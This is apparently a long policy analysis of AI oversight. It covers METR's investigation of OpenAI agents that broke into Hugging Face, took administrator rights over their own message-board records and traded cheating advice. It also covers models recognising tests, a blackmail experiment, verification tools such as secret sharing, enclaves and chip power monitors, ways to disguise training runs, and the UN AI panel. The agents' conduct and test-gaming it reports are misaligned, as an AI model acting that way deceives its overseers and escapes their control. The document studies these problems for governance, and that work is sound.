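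The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way will include the attackers but may miss agents that only exchanged advice on cheating. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, and the researchers could check them by picking messages at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. They also found that they had mistaken a leading agent's name for the name of a project stage. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have had to publish with the smaller sample and the mistake.

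From the start, METR's scope excluded whether the break-in belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems. METR also did not assess the company's investigation. The Decoder notes that METR estimates a full inquiry could take weeks or months. California's attorney general has since taken up the question of a pattern in a lawsuit that alleges 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested the claim, but unlike an invited researcher, an attorney general can ask a court to order the release of documents.

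Even within its scope, the investigation had weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents, which METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called "very credulous" about the reasoning in them. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the broad terms of the work, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where marked. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement in drafting the report and negotiating redactions. It stands by its conclusions, and its openness about this pressure counts in its favour, but an investigator that depends on invitations will always face it.

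### Evaluators inside the companies

A standing arrangement might make outsiders less dependent on invitations. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation. The joint group would disqualify Accenture under a standard that a group of evaluators had proposed in an open letter, which argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

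The arrangement with METR is stronger. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that in October six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Staff may speak to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot block publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators get less. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for instance, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

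OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi describes their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six from Apollo Research has four months to look for signs that models work secretly against their developers. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's tests and may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

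Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the team's members and chooses which staff they may meet. thezvi welcomes the work but concludes that it falls well short of Altman's promise, partly because none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That seems right, because the agreements are useful research projects but have fixed subjects, while an embedded evaluator with an employee's access could follow up on something unexpected.

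Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. This last provision deserves copying, because readers then know that a piece of evidence exists and that the company would not vouch for it. An earlier pilot lacked this provision. METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring agents in July and August 2026 and gave the company a 61-page report, but The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the public received only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

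The White House accord of 29 September is weaker than either pledge. It is voluntary and encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists its signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of its compliance, which is plausible. Public accounts of these agreements mention no comparable arrangement at the other four companies. So by late November, Anthropic had put its pledge into practice with one independent team, OpenAI had begun short pilots, and the accord had added little to what the two had already promised.

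### Who should receive the information

If firms must inform only one government, few parties still hold the information, and that government has its own interests. It may want to protect a domestic industry or keep a newly discovered hacking technique for its own use.

The EU offers a partial alternative, since a single report to the AI Office can serve 27 countries. The choice of recipient involves several trade-offs:

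| Recipient | Speed | Risk of leaks | Risk of capture | Use to countries without developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator | Fast, with a single address and deadline | Lowest | High, especially if it relies on the firm's expertise or favours a national industry | Small unless it shares |
| Several regulators | Fast if all accept the same form | Rises with each recipient | Lower, since a firm must sway all of them | Good for members, poor for others |
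| An international body | Often slow if states must consent to each step | Moderate, depending on staff and security | Less from firms, more from powerful states | Good if it may pass on what it learns |
| The public | Slow if the firm must first edit the material | Complete, since everyone has it | Low for readers, though the firm may control the text | Good for facts that need little expertise |

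Giving more regulators access to secret information raises the risk of a leak but lowers the risk that capture will keep a warning from being acted on. Suppose each regulator has a 2% chance of leaking a secret and a 30% chance of shelving a warning it ought to act on. With five regulators acting independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, while the chance that all five shelve the warning is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Adding regulators therefore makes sense when the main danger is inaction, but not when a leak would give away instructions for a weapon. If all five rely on the same briefing from the developer, they may well make the same mistake, and much of the benefit disappears.

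Different kinds of information should go to different recipients. In the Hugging Face case, the victim needed to know at once how the agents got in. Other regulators needed the date, the kind of system involved and a warning to search their own networks, none of which would have helped an attacker much. Only people able to study the training needed its details. A law could require the first regulator to forward the basic facts to every affected country by a deadline and share the dangerous details with fewer recipients. SB 53 contains no such duty towards foreign governments.

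### When a model recognises the test

Disclosure helps outsiders only if they can interpret what they receive. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure can overcome ordinary trade secrecy, such as that around the simple statistical tools some American courts use in sentencing, but becomes ineffective when a system can detect a test and adjust its behaviour. He thinks even full access to the weights and training logs would not solve this problem. His companion paper, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), adds that oversight requires overseers who can understand what they oversee.

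OpenAI reported in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that a new training method cut the rate at which the model o3 withheld or distorted information from 13% to 0.4%, but warned that models' growing ability to recognise tests may have confounded the result. If the training had only taught the model to spot some tests and behave perfectly in those, it would have had to spot about 97% of them to produce the same fall, because 3% of 13% is roughly 0.4%. Outsiders who see only the published score cannot distinguish this case from real improvement.

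More disclosure can help. If the developer also reported that the model recognised half the tests, a reader could treat its 0.8% rate in the other half as a better guide to how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. But researchers estimate recognition partly by reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that its results depend on that reasoning being trustworthy.

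Evidence can come from sources other than tests of honesty. OpenAI's agents revealed themselves through thousands of messages they sent one another during a test of hacking skill. Many facts that regulators need, such as when a company found an intrusion and whom it told, don't depend on whether the model is honest. Rost offers his pattern as a hypothesis. He alone rated the six arrangements he compared, and he notes that those facing the most capable systems may do badly simply because their designers made them weak.

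Overseers may also be unable to interpret a result, which can make a model look worse than it is. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an Anthropic experiment in which models threatened to expose a fictional user's affair. News reports seldom mentioned that the researchers had set out to produce this behaviour and had closed off the alternatives. The UK AI Security Institute criticised many such tests for lacking control conditions. A government that receives the set-up, the number of attempts and the results of a control test can judge the finding much better than one that receives only a transcript of the threat, though it still needs people who can interpret this information.

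The objection still mostly holds where a model can alter the records. By 19 July OpenAI's agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held their message board, and OpenAI made the copy for METR a day later. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have changed the board in any way that mattered, but cannot rule it out. A duty to disclose logs is much more useful if the developer must also keep them where its models cannot reach them.

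## Checking claims without revealing secrets

Each extra recipient of a secret makes a leak more likely, so developers and their home governments have a reason to share it with few others. But a recipient often needs only one fact. A regulator checking whether a training run stayed below a legal limit, for example, does not need the training data or the code. If the developer could prove that fact without revealing the rest, it could give the proof to every government at little extra risk. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board addressed this problem in a brief on frontier AI. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises the aim as verifying how developers train and test their systems without undermining confidentiality or competitive interests.

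### Structured transparency

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) called this aim "structured transparency" in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. For example, the handler of a bomb-sniffing dog learns whether a bag is safe and nothing else about it.

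With ordinary disclosure, the owner of information loses control over its use once a recipient has a copy. Disclosing one fact can also reveal others. A driver who shows her licence to prove her age shows her address too. She could show it to a trusted inspector who reports only her age, but then somebody has to monitor the inspector.

Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts. Take a developer that claims a training run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk:

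- Input privacy means that the checker can process the training records without reading them.
- Output privacy means that nobody can work back from the answer to the secrets. A single yes or no reveals little, but a regulator that may ask about any limit it likes can halve the possible range each time, and ten questions narrow it about a thousandfold.
- Input verification shows that the records come from the developer's real run.
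- Output verification shows that the checker did the agreed calculation.
- Flow governance settles who can change the arrangement, for example by adding a question.

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies the idea to AI and points out that it would let small actors audit information they cannot access, a position most states are in.

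### How arms inspectors did it

Arms inspectors faced the same problem long before AI, and they used mostly physical methods. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium each plant holds. Inspectors count the containers, weigh and sample some of them, and check whether the closing stock equals the opening stock plus receipts minus shipments. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container. The inspectors see quantities and parts of the plant, while other governments mainly learn whether the material is accounted for.

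Measurement error limits what this can show. If a plant processes 1,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, 10 kg could disappear without a clear signal, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kg may be enough for a bomb. The agency's best-known failure, however, came mainly from undeclared activity. In the 1980s its inspectors regularly found Iraq's declared material in order while Iraq pursued a secret enrichment programme, which they discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses what each of the agency's methods offers AI governance.

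Chemical plants have trade secrets, which makes them a closer parallel. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The host cannot refuse, but it can manage the inspectors' access. It may cover equipment, log off computers, limit the inspectors to a certain number of buildings of their choice, and restrict sample analysis to testing for certain listed chemicals. If it hides something, it must try to show in another way that the hidden thing is innocent. The inspectors then report what is relevant to the suspected violation. In the treaty's first 25 years, however, no member requested such an inspection, even of Syria. Investigators from the UN and the treaty's own organisation held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack in April 2017, almost three years after the last of its declared chemicals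 had left the country.

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. The host received a flight plan, examined the aircraft and put its own people on board. The cameras could show details down to about 30 cm, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. The host and the country that flew the aircraft both kept the images, and any other member could buy a copy, so a country without satellites could examine the same evidence as the United States. Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and along part of the Georgian border. The United States left in 2020, citing Russian violations, and Russia left the following year.

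Iraq hid whole sites, the members of the chemical treaty did not use their strongest inspection right, and Russia kept aircraft away from places others wanted to see. None of these failures came from a cover over a machine or the limits of a camera. Better ways of protecting secrets would have helped only if they had made governments more willing to allow or request inspections.

### Adding up secret numbers

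Cryptography can hide the inputs from everyone, including the inspector. Suppose that three developers, A, B and C, have had 4, 7 and 2 serious incidents. A regulator needs the total, but no developer wants to reveal its own count. They can use secret sharing, in which each splits its count into three numbers that add up to it modulo 100, meaning that only the last two digits of a sum matter. A picks 61 and 25 at random and then needs 18, because 61 + 25 + 18 = 104, which leaves 4. Each developer keeps one share and sends one to each of the others:

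| Developer | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | 25 | 18 | 4 |
| B | 40 | 39 | 28 | 7 |
| C | 15 | 70 | 17 | 2 |
| Total modulo 100 | 16 | 34 | 63 | 13 |

Each developer adds up the shares it holds and publishes only that total. The three published totals, 16, 34 and 63, add up to 113. Subtracting 100 leaves 13, the correct number of incidents.

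No developer has revealed its own count. A holds one of B's shares, 40, but learns nothing from it because B's count also depends on two other numbers A has not seen. A does learn a little from the total. If A and C pool their counts, they can subtract them from 13 and find B's 7. Any method that publishes the total has this weakness, so the scheme protects each developer better when more take part. The developers must also choose a modulus larger than any possible total, because here 113 incidents would also come out as 13.

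The more serious limit is that a false input gives a false total. If B enters 1 instead of 7, the result is 7 and the arithmetic is still correct. Even an honest count would have left out the Medicare break-in before OpenAI searched its old logs. So an auditor with a legal right to see the records still has to check the counts against them. The developer can make this easier with a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the records and published at the time. Without revealing the records, the string later lets the auditor confirm that nobody has altered them, but not that they were complete.

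### Zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Suppose an inspector cannot tell two metal samples apart, and a chemist claims that she can. The inspector puts them behind his back and either swaps them or leaves them as they were. He then shows them again, and the chemist says whether he swapped them. If she were guessing, she would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the inspector is convinced that she can tell the samples apart, but he still doesn't know how.

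For a training run, the procedure would be roughly this:

1. The developer publishes commitments to its training data, its code and the finished weights.
2. The developer and the regulator write the rule as a calculation, for example that this code, run on this data, produces these weights in fewer than 10²⁵ operations.
3. The developer's computers turn the calculation into equations and produce a proof that the committed values satisfy them.
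4. The regulator's computer checks the proof at points that the developer could not predict.

The developer, who produces the proof, does most of the computing. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving one step of light fine-tuning, which adjusts a small set of numbers added to an existing model, took about 17 seconds in the faster of two settings and 31 in the other. At 17 seconds each, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take 47 hours, while a laptop checked a combined proof of that many steps in 0.13 seconds. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a much faster way to certify the outcome of training a larger model, but its benchmarks used synthetic inputs. Neither result is close to a proof for a full frontier training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise concludes that methods for proving which data went into a model need more research before anyone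 can use them. Even a perfect proof covers only the run the developer chose to prove, so it cannot rule out other runs.

A secure enclave avoids most of the extra computation because it runs the program directly, in a part of the processor that keeps code and data encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read them. Suppose a British institute wants to run secret tests on an American developer's secret model. The hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement with a key from the manufacturer. The institute and the developer check the signature and confirm that this is the program they agreed on before they send in the encrypted tests and model weights. The program then runs the tests and releases the score.

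*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one manufacturer's enclaves, explains that users must trust the manufacturer, and must trust whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically. This arrangement works for a bank renting a cloud computer, but under an AI agreement the party housing the machine may be the one under inspection. The signature shows which program is running but does not show that it is correct, and a model inside an enclave can still recognise a test.

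Enclaves have a poor security record as well. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists repeated flaws in an earlier Intel design and notes that Nvidia's version did not yet work across several AI chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer generation that encrypts the links between chips in one system. This removes part of the limit, but frontier training can take thousands of chips.

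### Records of chip use

Computing hardware is easier to inspect than data or code because it is physical. Ansari describes a scheme by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which software built into each chip would regularly save a commitment to the weights it was training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check the saved records against the runs the developer had declared. If 1% of the chips took part in a hidden run, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. This holds however many chips the developer owns, as long as the inspectors sample from a complete list.

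Inspectors could also repeat part of the declared work and compare the results. *DiFR* (2025) explains that a model's answers can match exactly if the model, software and type of chip stay the same. Otherwise, tiny rounding differences appear, and inspectors need statistical tests to distinguish them from cheating.

Other methods observe the chip only from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. From the current alone, their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised the training in four ways. A detector trained without examples of the disguise being tested still caught at least 99% of three kinds. It caught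 only 48% to 88% of the fourth, depending on the model, until an extra rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a disguised run would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. A violator racing rivals may be unwilling to accept that delay.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else, so it doesn't need to foresee how prohibited work might be disguised. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. As a continuous monitor, it found all 188 hidden episodes in a day of recordings, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

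One alarm every 8.8 hours is still a lot for a large site. At that rate, 10,000 chips would raise about 1,100 alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms on many chips at once. A bad reference recording is a worse problem. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm almost constantly whenever the chip was idle, which made the mistake obvious. When the recording contained some training, the monitor could miss hidden training. Running known training as a test exposes only some of these faults, so inspectors have to audit the recording itself as well as the incident counts. Both studies used one chip, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector.

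### What is ready and what needs years

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states can already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project, but cannot yet verify rules on what happens inside data centres. They expect that five years of serious effort would make those rules verifiable. They are less sure about agreements to detect AI emergencies, and expect checks on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited.

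Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The readiness of these and related methods varies widely:

| Method | Readiness | Time, cost or main uncertainty |
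|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Could start with little preparation | Depends on staff loyalty and how well people lie (Baker and colleagues) |
| Inspection of data centres | Usable now | Takes much labour and is not continuous (Ansari) |
| Locating chips by response time | Near term | Under $1 million over several years (Ansari) |
| New devices outside the chip | Need design and testing | Perhaps only several months of focused work (Harack and colleagues) |
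| New meters inside the chip | Need research | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread (Ansari) |

A chip's response time limits how far it can be from a server, because signals cannot travel faster than light. A chip that answers within two milliseconds must be less than 300 km away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying such checks on exported chips first, along with requests to return randomly chosen chips at short notice, so that governments learn how well the methods work before a wider agreement depends on them.

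The estimate of several months for external devices looks optimistic. Harack and colleagues see many open questions about installing them at scale, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the chip-based and the external methods until research makes substantial progress. The later power studies are real progress on one part of the problem. Few people work on it, however, and the sources share authors. Miles Brundage co-wrote both of the 2025 reports, and Gabriel Kulp co-wrote one of them and one of the power studies, so agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be.

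### Hidden sites and shrinking runs

Iraq's example applies to AI because monitors on declared chips can't detect chips in an undeclared building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be and still be detected from outside. A site with 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

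They conclude that outsiders can mostly find sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody hides them. If someone does hide them, outsiders cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure is based on a single open study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Even a site of 10,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100. A site of 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, would reach 10²⁴ in the same time. One of the proposed treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above that level.

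Koopmanschap and Barten mainly propose tracking chips from the factory. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the memory those processors need, so inspectors could record each new chip and track it to a monitored site. Existing chips are harder to trace. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's about 20 million chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

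Checking claims by measuring computation gets harder each year as developers need less of it to produce the same abilities. New chip meters would take at least five and a half years to develop and put into wide use. If the computation needed for some dangerous ability halved annually, a run that took 10,000 chips at the start of that period would take about 220 by the end. Developers can also copy abilities from a large model into a small one, and Ansari reports that fine-tuning usually needs less than 1% of the original computation. Lower thresholds would cover more of these cases but would also subject universities and ordinary businesses to inspection.

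Baker and colleagues partly answer this objection by using records of computation to find out which models, data and code exist. Inspectors can then test those directly and don't have to judge danger by the amount of computation. But these methods are for work that takes thousands of chips for months, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small uses of a frontier model could also be dangerous.

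Developers may also spread a training run over many places. According to Ansari, companies have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether this approach can keep pace with the most advanced models. Harack and colleagues assume it will work well and conclude that verification must cover small data centres too. Baker and colleagues would count all chips under one owner's control as a single cluster, wherever they are. That rule would not cover a customer who rents a little computing power from each of several cloud companies. If the companies could tell that it was the same customer, they could add up its use without showing one another their sales, using the same secret-sharing method as for the incident counts.

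### Who builds the checking device

Chinese and American data centres would each have good reason to distrust a monitor built by a chip company from the other country. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so its maker cannot easily prove that it contains no hidden function. This is a strong argument against putting new meters inside chips, and the same problem affects existing enclaves.

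One proposal is to put the checking equipment outside the chip, where it can be simple enough to make in older factories that both sides supervise. The equipment would record cryptographic commitments to everything that passed through the network. A developer would later send its encrypted data to a neutral data centre that the states had built and guarded together. The centre would check that the data matched the commitments, run the agreed tests and release only the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device of this kind for the link between a data centre and the outside world. Nobody has yet shown that such a system works at scale, and the neutral centre would be an obvious target for spies.

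Ansari argues that the protection on chips, like the IAEA's seals, need only ensure that tampering leaves traces, because a state with a good laboratory can probably defeat the protection on one chip but could not practically do so on thousands. He considers a back door added at the factory a more serious threat, because it would affect every chip in the series. Joint production and using methods from different suppliers both help against that.

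Overlapping methods help only if they cover the same way of cheating. If monitors catch 99% of violations at declared sites but searches find only 40% of hidden sites, a violator will use a hidden site and have a 40% chance of being caught. A second monitor on the declared chips would add almost nothing. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are less precise than meters, but they can reveal both hidden sites and false records.

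## Scientific panels that assess the evidence

Disclosure and verification can settle single facts, but a government deciding on a rule has to weigh many studies that disagree. For example, employment fell roughly 15% in relative terms among Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, while researchers using Danish data found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The UN Panel cites both as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. This may be right, but the American figure covers one age group, so the results could also differ because the studies measured different people. A scientific panel makes many such judgements, so it matters who makes them and who can change them.

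### From scattered studies to an assessment

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the usual model for this work. A panel goes through roughly seven steps:

1. Governments set the mandate. The IPCC reviews published research and does none of its own. The UN Panel takes its restriction to non-military AI to rule out the misuse of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military.
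2. Somebody nominates experts and somebody chooses among them.
3. The panel or its member governments decide which questions the report will answer. A question left out here seldom gets back in.
4. The authors collect studies, judge their quality and say how sure they are. IPCC authors base their stated confidence on how much good evidence there is and how far it agrees.
5. Outsiders comment on the drafts, and the authors reply. The authors of the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change dealt with 78,007 comments.
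6. Somebody approves the text as final. This may be the authors themselves or the governments.
7. The panel publishes a long report and a short summary. Many officials read only the summary.

### Who writes and who approves

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) assesses the evidence on the loss of species, as the IPCC does for climate. At both bodies, governments help to set the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes this division of labour in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Governments have a much smaller part in the UN Panel and in the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain.

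| Body | Who chooses the authors | Who approves the text | Length of cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | A bureau that governments elect, largely from people governments nominate | Governments, line by line for the summary; they accept the chapters as a whole | 6 to 7 years |
| IPBES | An expert panel that governments elect; governments nominate at least 80% of the authors | As at the IPCC | 3 years |
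| *International AI Safety Report* | The chair and his team; governments nominate advisers | The chair and the writers | About 1 year, with shorter updates |
| UN Panel | The members write; the Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | The members | 1 year, with briefs in between |

AI changes too fast for the longer reporting cycles. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become about 3 to 8 times as long in one year, and 35 to 512 times as long in three. But longer cycles allow several rounds of review, which a yearly report can hardly match.

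The two AI bodies are also less separate than they appear in the table. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN Panel. The UN Panel cites the 2026 edition of that report when it writes that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. A government that finds this warning from both bodies should therefore not treat them as independent sources for it.

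### Approval line by line

At the end of an IPCC cycle, delegates from the 195 member governments meet the scientists who drafted the summary. The chair puts a sentence on a screen and asks for objections. If a delegate objects, the scientists explain the sentence or offer new wording, and a small group takes up hard disputes and reports back. The scientists can refuse any wording that the chapters do not support. The meeting moves on when nobody objects, so a single government can hold up a sentence, and text that delegates cannot agree on is usually left out.

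Consensus among 195 governments is hard to reach. Suppose each government independently had a 0.5% chance of insisting that a given sentence be removed. The sentence would then have about a 38% chance (0.995¹⁹⁵) of surviving. In practice, much more of the text survives because most delegates who object will accept a change of wording.

Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016). They found that government review and approval usually made summaries longer, by 17% to 53% in recent reports. In the one summary they followed through every stage, the authors had made most of the changes before the final meeting, mainly to make the text clearer and more rigorous. Changes at the meeting were more about policy relevance, further examples and shades of expert judgement. Text shrank where the subject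 was politically sensitive and consensus failed. Several of the researchers had helped to run the IPCC group that produced the summary they followed, so they were partly judging their own work.

The cases where governments cut text matter most to negotiators. At a 2014 meeting in Berlin on limiting emissions, governments removed figures from the summary showing emissions by country income group. The economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates had deleted almost 75% of the summary's text on that subject, including nearly all the examples. The full report kept the material, but fewer people read it than the summary.

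Governments get ownership of the findings in return. A delegate at climate talks can hardly dispute a finding that her own government approved word by word. Nobody has measured how much this ownership matters, and it clearly has limits. The United States took part in approving IPCC summaries for decades, then announced in January 2026 that it would leave both the IPCC and IPBES.

For AI, the exchange looks worse than it does for climate. Governments would be most likely to dispute sentences about which countries control the computing power and how little developers let others check, which are facts that most other states lack. Almost all the leading developers are based in the two countries whose governments are best placed to object. If the summary that Mach and colleagues followed is typical, a panel could get most of the benefit by taking written comments from governments and publishing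 replies, without giving governments a veto.

Before the UN Panel existed, Morse, Trager and Lall looked for a rigorous and politically legitimate design in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). Their paper *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a council of 40 member states, a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts and four working groups. States would have had a formal place to raise their concerns without all 193 having to review the text. The General Assembly instead created a single body of experts.

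### How the UN chose its Panel

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the Panel's 40 places. According to AP (2026), three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 names. The resolution that created the Panel allows no more than two members of the same nationality, and it has two American and two Chinese members.

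The General Assembly had created the Panel without a vote, but the United States asked for a vote on its members. According to the UN's account of the meeting, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, so 72 states did not vote. The members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

The American delegate called the Panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She said her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent. America's allies in Europe and Asia still voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Ukraine abstained because it objected to one member, the Russian AI governance expert Andrei Neznamov.

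A later vote, in November 2026, was much closer, with a committee of the General Assembly approving a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). This time the European Union objected as well as the United States. РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) describes the draft as a Russian one in support of the Panel and the Global Dialogue. The result is a poor measure of support for the Panel, since delegates may have been voting on the sponsor or on the UN's wider role in AI.

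### The preliminary report

The *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, in time for the first Global Dialogue. The members wrote it in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. They describe it as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts, which suggests it had little of the outside review that an IPCC report goes through. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

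The Panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found them fragmented and concentrated at the company level. Few are assessed for whether they work. Some have no means of measurement and others track only inputs, so governance risks becoming symbolic. The leading developers have begun to restrict models that cross certain risk thresholds, but they set the thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them.

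The UN Panel also thinks evaluators should examine the whole system in use, including the model's tools and users, not just the model. This matters for AI agents because a group of them can behave in ways that tests of a single agent would miss. Nobody has turned human oversight into a requirement that an inspector could measure. The Panel also wants regular talks between developers, states and scientists, and calls a UN platform one promising option. The Panel is not supposed to make recommendations, but this comes close to one, and it concerns the UN, which appointed the Panel.

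The UN Scientific Panel on AI's judgment of existing rules goes further than the evidence. The Panel calls current instruments insufficient, yet it lists their effectiveness among the subjects on which it cannot draw confident conclusions. If the effects of few instruments are measured, it is hard to show either that they work or that they fail. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the Panel concentrates on the inadequacy of largely untested frameworks and does not build on those in operation, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on generative AI.

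Between annual reports the Panel can publish thematic briefs, which according to Oweke get less scientific scrutiny. The first, in September 2026, dealt with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives the main conclusions. Researchers had long warned that humans could lose control of an AI system if it had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it to. According to Bengio, a real system had now met all three conditions. The Panel blamed neglected cybersecurity first, but it worried more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and to hide what they do.

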